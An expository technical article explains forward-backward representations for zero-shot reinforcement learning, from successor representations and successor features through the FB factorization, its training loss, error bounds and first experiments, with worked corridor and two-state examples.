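# Forward-backward representations in zero-shot reinforcement learning, and how far their embeddings can be read as goals

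## Before 2021: predicting the future separately from the reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, can learn from experience to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. The reward defines the task, so if it changes, an ordinary agent has to train again, even if its environment is the same. Forward-backward (FB) representations, which date from 2021, are one way to avoid this retraining. The agent first learns about its environment without any reward. A short calculation then turns any new reward into a vector, a list of numbers that selects a behavior. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2023) defines the general aim, zero-shot reinforcement learning, as producing a good policy for a newly given reward with only elementary computations and no further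 learning or planning.

The vector stands for the task, but whether a person could tell from it what the agent is trying to do depends on what its numbers refer to. In most methods before FB, this was simple to work out because a person had chosen and named the quantities.

### A corridor with four cells

A robot is in a corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. The cell it occupies is the *state*. The robot has two *actions*, a step left and a step right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action in each state, such as "always step right". Cell 4 holds a charger, so the *reward function* $r$ gives 10 for each arrival in cell 4 (staying there counts as arriving again) and 0 for the other cells. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward by a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, here one half, so later rewards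 count for less.

The *Q-function* is the discounted total reward that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows a policy $\pi$:

$$Q_r^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_{t+1})\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\;a_0=a,\;\pi\Big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over whatever is random in the environment or the policy. If the robot starts in cell 1 and always steps right, it passes through cells 2 and 3 and then collects 10 on every step, for a total of $10\times(\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\dots)=5$. If it first bumps into the left wall, it collects each reward one step later and the total is 2.5, so stepping right is the better first move. Choosing the action with the highest Q-value in every state gives a policy at least as good as the one whose Q-values were used. Many algorithms find the best policy by repeatedly improving it this way and then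 estimating the new policy's Q-values.

Now suppose that water leaks into cell 3 and each arrival there costs 4. The old Q-values are wrong, yet nothing about how the robot moves has changed. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, supplied the object that keeps these two things apart, the *successor representation*. It records how much discounted time the agent will spend in each state, whatever that state happens to be worth:

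$$M^{\pi}(s,a,x)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbf{1}\{s_{t+1}=x\}\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\;a_0=a,\;\pi\Big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise. (Some authors start the count at the current state instead of the next one, which adds an entry for the state where the agent already stands.) For the robot in cell 1 that steps right ever after, the values are these:

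| First action | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Left | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Each row adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)=2$, the total discounted time available. To get a Q-value, multiply each entry by the reward of its cell and add:

$$Q_r^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{x}M^{\pi}(s,a,x)\,r(x),\qquad\text{or}\qquad Q_r^{\pi}=M^{\pi}r.$$

With the charger and the puddle, stepping right is worth $0.5\times10-0.5\times4=3$ and stepping left is worth 1.5. The robot needed no new experience to compute these values. The Q-function is linear in the reward, so doubling the reward doubles the Q-values, and adding two rewards adds their Q-values.

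An agent can learn $M$ without seeing any reward. After a transition from $s$ to $s'$, it corrects its estimate for every state $x$ by a small multiple of

$$\mathbf{1}\{s'=x\}+\gamma M(s',a',x)-M(s,a,x),$$

where $a'$ is the action that $\pi$ chooses in $s'$. This is temporal-difference learning, the standard technique of moving a prediction towards the latest observation plus the discounted prediction one step later, with "did I arrive at $x$?" in the place of the reward. The gain from doing so is easy to overstate. For a table of states and a fixed, deterministic reward, as Blier, Tallec and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values*, showed, learning $M$ first and multiplying by the reward afterwards is equivalent to learning the values directly. The detour pays when the reward arrives late or changes, or when the learner generalizes from one state to another.

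Dayan himself was concerned with generalization, and he argued that states should have similar representations when their successors are similar. His earlier paper, *Navigating through Temporal Difference*, considered an agent on a grid with a barrier that it cannot cross. Two cells on opposite sides of the barrier are neighbors on the map, but the paths that lead out of them may have little in common. Neuroscientists have used the same matrix to model how the hippocampus maps a maze, as *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* recounts.

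The table describes only one policy, however. If the charger moves to cell 1, the table for "always step right" correctly favors a step left from cell 2. But in cell 3 both actions score zero, because a robot that steps left once and then keeps stepping right never reaches cell 1. $M^{\pi}$ lets us evaluate the policy $\pi$ under every reward, but it does not contain the best policy for each of them.

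### When no state ever comes back

A robot arm or a walking figure has continuous joint angles, and the chance that it returns to exactly the same configuration is zero. A table of states is then impossible, and so is the obvious training signal, a reward of 1 for hitting the target state exactly, because no trajectory ever hits it. Blier and colleagues replaced the table with a *successor measure*, which assigns discounted time to regions of the state space:

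$$M^{\pi}(s,a,X)=\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr(s_{t+1}\in X\mid s,a,\pi)\quad\text{for each region }X.$$

To learn it, they model a density $m$ relative to the *training distribution* $\rho$, which describes how often each state occurs in the data:

$$M^{\pi}(s,a,dx)\approx m(s,a,x)\,\rho(dx),\qquad Q_r^{\pi}(s,a)\approx\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[m(s,a,x)\,r(x)\big].$$

The $dx$ stands for a tiny region around $x$. A high value of $m$ means that the agent will spend a lot of time near $x$ compared with how often $x$ appears in the data. Measuring relative to $\rho$ is practical because we can estimate the average on the right by sampling states from the dataset, without needing a formula for $\rho$.

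The vanishing reward disappears as a problem once one notices that every step reaches *some* target, namely the state where the agent has just arrived. With the count starting at the next state, the update for the parameters $\theta$ of the model $m$ follows

$$\partial_\theta m(s,a,s')+\partial_\theta m(s,a,x)\,\big(\gamma\,m(s',a',x)-m(s,a,x)\big),$$

where $s\to s'$ is a recorded transition and $x$ is another state drawn independently from the data. The first term raises the density at the state actually reached. The second brings the density at $x$ into line with the prediction made one step later. Blier and colleagues proved that updates of this kind have finite variance even in continuous spaces, where the naive method breaks down.

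They also compare the successor measure with the *goal-dependent value function*, which gives the value of the best policy for reaching each target state. Its policy changes with the goal, which removes the problem in cell 3 of the corridor. But it cannot handle a reward spread over many states, such as a charger together with a puddle, because when each goal has its own policy, the value of a mixture of goals is not the mixture of their values. A zero-shot method needs the best policy for every reward, but the successor measure covers all rewards for only a single policy, and the goal-dependent value function covers the best policies for single-state rewards only.

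### Predictions that a person has named

A separate line of work, which began from the question of how a robot might store knowledge, dropped the assumption that the quantity to predict is a reward. In the *Horde* architecture, a robot runs many small learners in parallel, each with a prediction or a goal of its own. Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, called the underlying object a *general value function*. Writing $c$ for the signal to add up and $h$ for a payoff at the end, it is

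$$q(s,a;\pi,\gamma,c,h)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=t+1}^{T}c(S_k)+h(S_T)\;\Big|\;S_t=s,\;A_t=a,\;\pi,\gamma\Big].$$

The sum stops at a random time $T$, with probability $1-\gamma(s)$ on arrival in a state $s$. If $\gamma$ is constant and $h$ is zero, this is the ordinary Q-function with $c$ as the reward. Sutton and colleagues call $c$ a pseudo-reward, but today it is usually called a *cumulant*.

In one example, the policy is "drive forward", $c$ is 1 on every step, and the count stops when the front proximity sensor passes a threshold. The prediction is the number of steps until the robot hits something. A similar learner estimated how long a spinning wheel would take to stop, and its estimate adapted when the experimenters moved the robot from carpet into the air and then onto a wooden floor. In another trial, eight learners each treated a different sensor reading as the reward while the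 robot spun left and right at random for 100,000 time steps. All eight learned to maximize their sensor nearly as well as possible. Learning one such policy by following it took about 25,000 steps, so learning eight at once took only about four times as many steps as learning one.

The cumulants of such a learner are hand-designed. The designer chooses a signal, such as the magnetometer or front light sensor reading, and the learner outputs a forecast of it, so we know what the learner's target is.

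*Successor features* join these named signals to Dayan's separation of future and reward. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, began from a list of $d$ features $\varphi$ of each step and supposed that the reward is a weighted sum of them. In a form where the features depend only on the state reached,

$$r(x)=\varphi(x)^{\top}w,\qquad \psi^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^{t}\varphi(s_{t+1})\;\Big|\;s,a,\pi\Big],\qquad Q_r^{\pi}(s,a)=\psi^{\pi}(s,a)^{\top}w.$$

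The product $\varphi^{\top}w$ multiplies matching entries and adds them up. Each coordinate of $\psi$ is a general value function with one feature as its cumulant, and an agent can learn it by the same methods as any Q-function. In the corridor, the features "arrived in water" and "arrived at the charger" are enough to represent the puddle and the charger. For a first step right from cell 1, $\psi=(0.5,\,0.5)$. The task is $w=(-4,\,10)$, so $\psi^{\top}w=3$, as before.

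The weights now are the task. Barreto and colleagues compare them to the changing "taste" of an animal, for which water or food becomes more or less desirable as it gets thirsty or hungry. One of their tests put an agent in four connected rooms with objects of three classes, where the reward for each class changed every 20,000 steps over a sequence of 250 tasks. Knowing the features, the agent could reuse its old policies by *generalized policy improvement*. It evaluates all of them under the new weights and, in each state, takes the action with the highest score under any of them:

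$$\pi(s)\in\arg\max_a\max_i\;\psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)^{\top}w.$$

Average return was more than double that of an earlier transfer method, whose return was roughly double that of plain Q-learning. The paper also proves that the loss against the best policy is at most $\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\big(\varphi_{\max}\min_j\lVert w-w_j\rVert+\epsilon\big)$. Here $w$ is the new task's weight vector, $w_j$ are the weight vectors of the tasks already solved, $\varphi_{\max}$ is the largest size of the feature vector and $\epsilon$ is the error in the learned Q-values. An agent that has solved a task with similar weights should therefore do well on the new one.

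In the four rooms, agents that learned their own features from the first 20 tasks reached good performance faster than agents given the exact, hand-designed ones, which slightly weakens the appeal of named features. Barreto and colleagues suggest that the learned features give a denser signal because they are active nearly everywhere, whereas a hand-designed feature such as "picked up an object" is zero on most steps.

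### One vector for the task and the policy

A library of old policies can lack the behavior that a new task needs. *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a traveler in a new city, where the features are the quality of the coffee and of the food. The traveler knows the best café and the best restaurant, and can also explore, at a small penalty, to find places that serve both. A policy for coffee alone goes straight to the café, and a policy for food alone goes straight to the restaurant. Neither explores, so no combination of the two finds a place that suits someone who wants both.

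Their remedy was to learn successor features for a whole continuum of policies. A reward determines its best policies, so the weights of a task can double as the label of a policy. With $z$ for the label,

$$\psi(s,a,z)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^{t}\varphi(s_{t+1})\;\Big|\;s,a,\pi_z\Big],\qquad \pi_z(s)=\arg\max_a\psi(s,a,z)^{\top}z.$$

These are *universal successor features*. The definition is circular because $\psi$ and the policy depend on each other, and training has to make them agree. The features of a recorded step give its reward under any weights, so the same data can train every policy $\pi_z$, including ones the agent has never carried out. For a new task $w$, the agent sets $z=w$ and follows $\pi_z$. *Robust Successor Features (2026)* still starts from this construction.

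Borsa and colleagues tested universal successor features in a simulated room, seen from a first-person view, that contained TVs, balls, hats and balloons. Each type of object had a feature that equaled 1 when the agent collected an object of that type, so the weights $(1,-1,0,0)$ describe the task of collecting TVs, avoiding balls, and ignoring hats and balloons. Training used only the four tasks with a weight of 1 on a single type of object. The agents still did fairly well on new combinations, including some with negative weights, which never appeared in training. Universal successor features also beat networks that took the task as an input without using the linear structure. Reusing the four training policies worked better than setting $z=w$, but the gap nearly closed when training sampled $z$ from a wider region. The vector therefore describes the task exactly, but how well the agent's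 behavior matches it depends on the training.

*Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features (2019)* calls the weights a "task vector". Such a vector is attractive to people who want to know what an agent is pursuing, because it puts the objective in one place, where they can inspect or change it before the agent acts, instead of spreading it across a network's parameters. When every coordinate also has a name, they can read the vector as a short list of what raises the reward and what lowers it.

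The robot's behavior reveals less about the task than the weight vector does. In the corridor, the weights $(-4,10)$ and $(0,10)$ both send the robot straight to the charger, and only the vector shows that the first task penalizes the water. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a general difficulty for task embeddings, because different rewards can produce indistinguishable behavior.

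### Rewards outside the list

A reward does not usually arrive as a list of weights. Given a reward function or some samples of it, the standard step is a linear regression, which finds the weighted sum of features closest to the reward on the training data:

$$z_r=\arg\min_z\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[(r(x)-\varphi(x)^{\top}z)^2\big]=\big(\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[\varphi\varphi^{\top}]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[\varphi\,r].$$

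Touati and colleagues explain that the policy $\pi_{z_r}$ is optimal if $r$ is exactly a weighted sum of the features and $\psi$ is exact. For other rewards, the agent optimizes the closest fit, which can be useless. Suppose someone wants the corridor robot to wait in cell 2. Both features, water and charger, are zero there, so the regression returns $z_r=(0,0)$. Every action in every cell then has the value zero, and the robot has no basis for choosing between actions. A reward of zero everywhere would give the same vector, so a reader cannot tell from the vector that the goal was lost.

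Barreto and colleagues observe that the linear form is not restrictive in itself, because one can always add the reward as another feature. But this requires knowing the reward before training, and zero-shot learning is supposed to work without that knowledge. In their experiment with a simulated two-joint arm, the task was to reach one of 12 target regions, and the features were the negative distances to the centers of those regions. A thirteenth target elsewhere would have required another feature or an approximation.

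The obvious way to cover every goal is to use one feature per state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. Successor features then reduce to Dayan's successor representation, and the weight vector is the reward function written out in full. This vector is perfectly legible, but it has as many entries as there are states. The corridor needs four entries. A machine with ten joints, each rounded to ten positions, needs ten billion, even ignoring velocities, and without rounding the list is infinite.

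A short list of features therefore leaves out most rewards, and a complete list is too long to learn. *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features* lists the source of the features as the first obstacle to using the method. According to Touati and colleagues, people had mostly written features by hand or learned them using prior knowledge of the kind of tasks to come. The successor measure offered another source, since it describes how states lead to one another without a list of features. In 2021, the forward-backward method began to learn features from it, without anyone having to name them.

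## 2021: the forward-backward factorization

A zero-shot method needs a successor measure for every policy that might be optimal for some future reward. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, compressed these measures into two learned functions. The *forward embedding* $F(s,a,z)$ takes a state, an action and the label $z$ of a policy, and returns a $d$-dimensional vector that summarizes what will follow. The *backward embedding* $B(x)$ returns a vector of the same length for a state $x$ that the agent might reach. Training adjusts both functions so that the inner product of their outputs predicts where the agent will spend its time.

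### The definition, and why it gives optimal policies

Two functions $F$ and $B$ form a forward-backward representation if, for every vector $z$,

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,dx)=F(s,a,z)^{\top}B(x)\,\rho(dx),\qquad \pi_z(s)=\arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^{\top}z.$$

In the equation for $M$, the product $F^{\top}B$ replaces the density $m$ that Blier and colleagues modeled. The rule for $\pi_z$ is the one Borsa and colleagues used for universal successor features, with $F$ instead of $\psi$. Because $B$ does not depend on $z$, all policies share one set of vectors for destinations, and $F$ must encode whatever distinguishes the policies.

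Touati and Ollivier count time from the current state and action, and their $B$ takes both a state and an action. The formulas here follow the later version by Touati and colleagues, which starts counting one step later and lets $B$ depend on the state alone. The argument is the same in both versions. Counting from the current step puts a spike of probability on the starting state and action, which no smooth function can match exactly in a continuous space, but Touati and Ollivier found that this caused no trouble in practice.

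To bring in a reward, we can put the factorized measure into the formula for the Q-function. The average runs over $x$, and $F$ does not depend on $x$, so $F$ comes out of it:

$$Q_r^{\pi_z}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[F(s,a,z)^{\top}B(x)\,r(x)\big]=F(s,a,z)^{\top}z_r,\qquad z_r=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[r(x)B(x)\big].$$

The reward now affects the value only through the *task vector* $z_r$, the average of $r(x)B(x)$ over the training data. This formula gives the value of every policy $\pi_z$ under every reward, but nothing so far makes any of them good at the task.

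The last step is to choose $z=z_r$. The Q-function of $\pi_{z_r}$ for the reward $r$ is then $F(s,a,z_r)^{\top}z_r$, and $\pi_{z_r}$ is by definition the policy that picks the action with the highest value of exactly this expression. It is greedy for its own Q-function. Choosing the highest-valued action in every state usually turns a policy into a better one, but here it returns the same policy. If we write $Q$ for this Q-function, then

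$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[r(s')+\gamma\,Q(s',\pi_{z_r}(s'))\big]=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[r(s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big].$$

The first equality holds for any policy, and the second holds because $\pi_{z_r}$ always takes the best-valued action. The result is the *Bellman optimality equation*, which only the Q-function of an optimal policy satisfies. Touati and Ollivier proved that if the factorization is exact, $\pi_{z_r}$ is optimal for every bounded reward $r$. Unlike the corresponding result for successor features, the theorem does not require the reward to be a weighted sum of features fixed in advance. But it needs data from every part of the state space that the agent can reach, because a density relative to $\rho$ cannot describe visits to states that never occur in $\rho$.

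The definition is circular, as it was for universal successor features. $F$ has to describe the future under $\pi_z$, but $\pi_z$ depends on $F$. A solution is a fixed point, where the policy derived from $F$ is the same policy whose future $F$ describes. (Whether training reaches one is a separate question, which later work took up.)

### Two states, worked exactly

Consider an environment with two states, L and R, and two actions, "stay" and "switch". The discount factor is one half, and the data contain both states equally often, so $\rho(L)=\rho(R)=\tfrac12$. Let

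$$B(L)=(\sqrt2,\,0),\qquad B(R)=(0,\,\sqrt2).$$

The factorization requires $M(s,a,L)=\tfrac12\cdot\sqrt2\cdot F_1$, where $F_1$ is the first coordinate of $F$, and likewise for R and the second coordinate. Solving for $F$ gives $F=\sqrt2\,(M(s,a,L),\,M(s,a,R))$, which is $\sqrt2$ times the pair of discounted times in L and R.

Now suppose that each arrival in R earns a reward of 1 and L earns nothing. The task vector is

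$$z=\tfrac12\cdot0\cdot B(L)+\tfrac12\cdot1\cdot B(R)=\big(0,\,\tfrac{\sqrt2}{2}\big).$$

A natural guess for $\pi_z$ is "go to R and stay there". Under this policy, the values are these:

| State and first action | Time in (L, R) | $F$ | $F^{\top}z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, stay | (1, 1) | $(\sqrt2,\sqrt2)$ | 1 |
| L, switch | (0, 2) | $(0,2\sqrt2)$ | 2 |
| R, stay | (0, 2) | $(0,2\sqrt2)$ | 2 |
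| R, switch | (1, 1) | $(\sqrt2,\sqrt2)$ | 1 |

From L, switching is worth 2 and staying is worth 1. From R, staying is better. The greedy policy is therefore the one we guessed, so the guess is consistent. These values are also the correct Q-values, since a reward of 1 on every step adds up to $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots=2$, and delaying the rewards by one step halves that total.

A wrong guess fails this check. If $\pi_z$ were "always stay", staying in L would give the times $(2,0)$ and a score of 0, while switching would give $(0,2)$ and a score of 2. The greedy action in L would then be to switch, which contradicts the guess.

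Other rewards need no new $B$. In general $z=\tfrac{\sqrt2}{2}\,(r(L),\,r(R))$, so a reward of 1 in L and 3 in R gives $z=(\tfrac{\sqrt2}{2},\tfrac{3\sqrt2}{2})$. The best policy is still to go to R, so the column for $F$ stays the same, and the scores from L become 6 for switching and 4 for staying. Every $z$ whose second coordinate is larger than its first shares this $F$. When the first coordinate is larger, the best policy goes to L and $F$ jumps to different values. Touati and Ollivier point out that such jumps are a general feature of the problem, because a tiny change in a reward can switch the best action, which hardly changes the return but completely changes the states that the agent visits. The network for $F$ takes $z$ as input and has to approximate these jumps.

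### How long the vectors have to be

An exact solution always exists in a finite environment if the vectors are long enough. Touati and Ollivier construct one with $d$ equal to the number of states times the number of actions, by giving each state-action pair its own coordinate in $B$. (If $B$ depends only on the state, one coordinate per state is enough, which is why the example has two.) The task vector is then the full reward function, with each entry multiplied by how often that state-action pair occurs in the data. This is the same complete list that was too long to learn for anything larger than a corridor. In a continuous space, no finite $d$ makes the factorization exact.

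The hope is that much shorter vectors will do nearly as well, and for some families of tasks this is provable. Touati and Ollivier give the example of a ring of $k$ cells, where the agent can step left, step right or stay. Place the cells around a circle and let $B(s)$ be the two coordinates of cell $s$:

$$B(s)=\big(\cos\tfrac{2\pi s}{k},\,\sin\tfrac{2\pi s}{k}\big).$$

Let $F(s,a)$ be the coordinates of the cell that the action leads to. For a goal $g$, $F(s,a)^{\top}B(g)$ equals $\cos(2\pi(s+a-g)/k)$, where $a$ is $-1$, 0 or 1. This is highest for the action that brings the agent closest to $g$. Two-dimensional vectors are therefore enough to reach any of the $k$ cells by the shortest path, however large $k$ is, and an $n$-dimensional grid that wraps around at the edges needs only $2n$ dimensions. These vectors do not reproduce the successor measure, because the cosine is negative for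 half of the ring, and they work only for reaching single goals. Touati and Ollivier could not show that their training procedure finds such low-dimensional solutions.

### The training loss

Like the Q-function, the successor measure obeys a one-step rule. The discounted time that the agent spends near $x$ is the chance of arriving there on the next step, plus the discounted time that it spends there afterwards:

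$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,dx)=P(dx\mid s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[M^{\pi_z}(s',\pi_z(s'),dx)\big],$$

where $P$ is the environment's transition probability. Training replaces $M$ with $F^{\top}B\rho$ and penalizes the squared difference between the two sides, measured relative to $\rho$. In the version of Touati and colleagues, this works out to

$$\mathcal L(F,B)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(F(s,a,z)^{\top}B(x)-\gamma\,\bar F(s',\pi_z(s'),z)^{\top}\bar B(x)\big)^2\Big]-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[F(s,a,z)^{\top}B(s')\big]+\text{const}.$$

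Here $(s,a,s')$ is a recorded transition, $x$ is another state drawn independently from the data, and the bars mark older copies of the two networks.

The squared part keeps successive predictions consistent, and the part with $B(s')$ raises the prediction for the state actually reached, as in the update by Blier and colleagues that Touati and Ollivier adapted. If the squared part were used alone, two networks that output zero everywhere would minimize it.

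The term with $B(s')$ comes from expanding the square. One of the products is $F^{\top}B(x)$ times the unknown ratio $P(dx\mid s,a)/\rho(dx)$. Averaging over $x\sim\rho$ cancels the $\rho$ in the denominator and leaves an average of $F^{\top}B$ over next states drawn from $P$, and the recorded $s'$ is one such state. The square of the ratio does not involve $F$ or $B$, so it is part of the constant. Every transition therefore provides a training signal, even in a continuous space.

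The two-state example shows how the parts of the loss balance. Take the transition from L to R by switching, and let $m$ be the current prediction $F(L,\text{switch},z)^{\top}B(R)$. Suppose the older networks are already correct. The discounted prediction one step later, for an agent that stays in R, is then $\tfrac12\cdot4=2$. Half of the sampled states $x$ are R, so the part of the loss that involves $m$ is

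$$\tfrac12(m-2)^2-2m.$$

This is smallest at $m=4$. The true density is also 4, since the agent spends a discounted time of 2 in R and R makes up half of the data. Without the $-2m$ term, the minimum would be at 2, and repeated training would keep halving the prediction toward zero.

The older copies, called *target networks*, are standard in reinforcement learning. If the prediction and its target came from the same network, each update would move the target too. Touati and Ollivier hold the copies fixed during a batch of updates and then move them slightly towards the current networks. Because the loss is computed against these targets, its value during training does not measure how far $F^{\top}B$ is from the real successor measure.

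Each update also needs a choice of $z$. The sampled vectors act as practice tasks. Di Ventura and colleagues call FB training "pseudo reward-free" because it optimizes policies for invented rewards instead of real ones. In 2021, $z$ had a random direction and a random length. The lengths came from a heavy-tailed distribution, because vectors drawn from a normal distribution in many dimensions all have nearly the same length. A formula then limits each vector's length before it enters $F$, which loses little because doubling a reward does not change the best policy. The learner can try any number of vectors on the same transition, so practice tasks need no extra data. Touati and colleagues later drew half of the vectors at random from a sphere and set the other half to $B(s)$ for states $s$ from the data, so half of the practice consisted of reaching states that occur in the data.

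One more loss concerns $B$ alone. Doubling $B$ and halving $F$ leaves every prediction unchanged, and so do many other paired transformations. To remove most of this freedom, training pushes $B$ towards

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[B(x)B(x)^{\top}\big]=\mathrm{Id},$$

where $\mathrm{Id}$ is the identity matrix. Each coordinate of $B$ then has an average square of 1 over the data, and the product of any two different coordinates averages to zero. The vectors in the two-state example satisfy this condition, which is where the $\sqrt2$ comes from. The penalty is the squared distance from the identity, and the learner can estimate it from pairs of independent states:

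$$\mathbb{E}_{x,x'\sim\rho}\big[(B(x)^{\top}B(x'))^2-\lVert B(x)\rVert^2-\lVert B(x')\rVert^2\big]+\text{const}.$$

The orthonormality condition pushes the vectors of unrelated states towards right angles and stops them from shrinking to zero. Rotating all the vectors together still satisfies the condition, so it does not determine what any single coordinate represents.

When $B$ satisfies the condition exactly, the best $F$ for that $B$ is the successor features of $B$ under $\pi_z$. The task vector $z_r$ is then also the result of linearly regressing the reward on $B$, as earlier methods did with their own features. The mathematics of universal successor features still applies, but training now produces the features as well.

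### The algorithm in words

With these pieces in place, the procedure of Touati and Ollivier is short:

1. Draw a random $z$ and let the agent act for an episode, mostly according to $\pi_z$ but with some random actions. Store the transitions $(s,a,s')$, without rewards. Repeat for a few episodes. An existing dataset can replace this step.
2. Draw 128 stored transitions, 128 other stored states to serve as destinations $x$, and 128 new vectors $z$, one for each transition.
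3. For each transition, use the target copy of $F$ to work out what $\pi_z$ would do in the next state.
4. Compute the main loss over all $128\times128$ combinations of a transition and a destination, and add the penalty on $B$.
5. Adjust $F$ and $B$ by one gradient step. After 40 rounds of steps 2 to 5, move the target copies 5% of the way towards the current networks and return to step 1.

In step 3, the learner replaces the strict maximum over actions with probabilities that rise with $F^{\top}z$, because a tiny change in $F$ can change which action has the maximum. This works for a short list of actions. For continuous actions, such as a robot's motor commands, Touati and colleagues trained a third network that takes $s$ and $z$ and outputs an action with a high value of $F^{\top}z$.

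After training, the networks stay fixed, and how the user obtains $z$ depends on how the task arrives. To reach a state $g$, the vector is simply $B(g)$, since the scale of the reward does not matter. To reach $g$ while avoiding the states $g_1,\dots,g_k$, the user can set

$$z=B(g)-\lambda\sum_i B(g_i),$$

where $\lambda$ controls how strongly to avoid them. If the reward is a known formula, the average of $r(x)B(x)$ over stored states gives the vector. If the agent can only observe rewards as it goes along, it has to collect samples. The resulting error grows with $\sqrt{d/N}$ for $N$ samples, so longer vectors need more of them.

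The reward samples must come from the same distribution as the training data. Suppose the reward in the two-state example is 3 at L and 1 at R, so the best policy goes to L. If 90% of the reward samples come from R, the plain average gives $(0.3\sqrt2,\,0.9\sqrt2)$, and the agent goes to R because the second coordinate is larger. Touati and Ollivier correct for this by fitting the reward as a weighted sum of the coordinates of $B$, then multiplying the weights by the average of $BB^{\top}$ over the training data. Here this restores the correct vector, $(1.5\sqrt2,\,0.5\sqrt2)$. The correction is exact whenever the reward is such a weighted sum.

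### What an imperfect factorization guarantees

Since real networks only approximate the successor measure, the optimality theorem would be of little use if small errors could ruin the policy. Touati and Ollivier proved that they cannot. Suppose that for the reward $r$ and every state-action pair $(s,a)$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big|F(s,a,z_r)^{\top}B(x)-m^{\pi_{z_r}}(s,a,x)\Big|\le\varepsilon,$$

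where $m^{\pi_{z_r}}$ is the true density for the policy $\pi_{z_r}$. Then, from any starting state, the return of $\pi_{z_r}$ is within

$$\frac{3\,\varepsilon\,\max|r|}{1-\gamma}$$

of the best possible return.

The proof first shows that the score $F^{\top}z_r$ differs from the policy's true Q-value by at most $\varepsilon\max|r|$, because $z_r$ weights the errors by the reward. The policy is greedy for the score, so the score is the exact optimal Q-function for a reward that differs from $r$ by at most $2\varepsilon\max|r|$. Changing the reward changes optimal values by at most the size of that change divided by $1-\gamma$, so the score is within $2\varepsilon\max|r|/(1-\gamma)$ of the optimal Q-function for $r$. Adding the gap between the score and the policy's Q-value gives a total of at most $3\varepsilon\max|r|/(1-\gamma)$, which is the bound.

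The condition is demanding because the error, averaged over destinations $x$, must be small for every $s$ and $a$, including combinations that are rare in the data. The prediction may still be poor for a few destinations. A low training loss does not establish the condition, since the loss measures the inconsistency between successive predictions on recorded transitions. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can have a return above 100, and the bound is $300\,\varepsilon$, so it guarantees nothing unless $\varepsilon$ is below one third. Since the density itself averages 100, the prediction would have to be accurate to about a third of a percent.

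Touati and Ollivier also give less pessimistic results. In finite environments, only errors at state-action pairs one step away from the optimal path matter. For continuous spaces, they use an error measure that gives little weight to small displacements, which works for rewards that change gradually across the space.

Di Ventura and colleagues extended the bound by separating two sources of error. Vectors of length $d$ may be too short to factorize the successor measure, and the networks may fail to learn the best factorization that exists at that length. They measured both errors in a grid of four rooms with 104 cells, which was small enough for them to calculate every quantity exactly. As $d$ grew, the factorization error fell and the learning error rose. This suggests that longer vectors make the best factorization harder to learn, although the experiment used a simple interpolation formula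 for $F$ rather than a neural network.

### The first experiments

Touati and Ollivier tested the method in four environments, mainly on reaching a given goal, so that they could compare it with methods built for that purpose. The baseline was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns Q-values, with the goal added as an input. In one environment the DQN also needed *hindsight experience replay*, which relabels a failed attempt as a successful one at reaching wherever the agent ended up.

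| Environment | Input to $F$ | Input to $B$ | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete maze, an 11 × 11 grid with four rooms | Current cell | Cell | DQN |
| Continuous maze with noisy movement | Position | Position | DQN |
| FetchReach, a simulated robot arm | 10 joint positions and velocities | Position of the gripper | DQN |
| Ms. Pacman, an Atari game | Four grayscale screen images | Position of the player | DQN with hindsight replay |

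The goals in Ms. Pacman were the 148 screen positions the player can reach. An episode ended when a monster caught the player, so the agent had to learn to avoid monsters to reach most goals. Each method ran with three random seeds, for 800 training rounds of 1,000 gradient steps. In the discrete maze, the score was the return as a fraction of the best possible return. In the other environments, it was the share of attempts that ended close enough to the goal.

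In all four environments, FB improved as $d$ grew, and at the best $d$ it matched the baseline. It needed no more experience than the baseline, and in Ms. Pacman it learned faster. DQN without hindsight replay failed completely in Ms. Pacman. About 100 dimensions were enough for FB in that game, even though the input is raw images. Short vectors failed most clearly in the discrete maze, where the agent with $d=25$ often stopped in the cell next to its goal, which earns no reward when only the exact cell counts. The estimated values peaked much more sharply at the goal with $d=75$.

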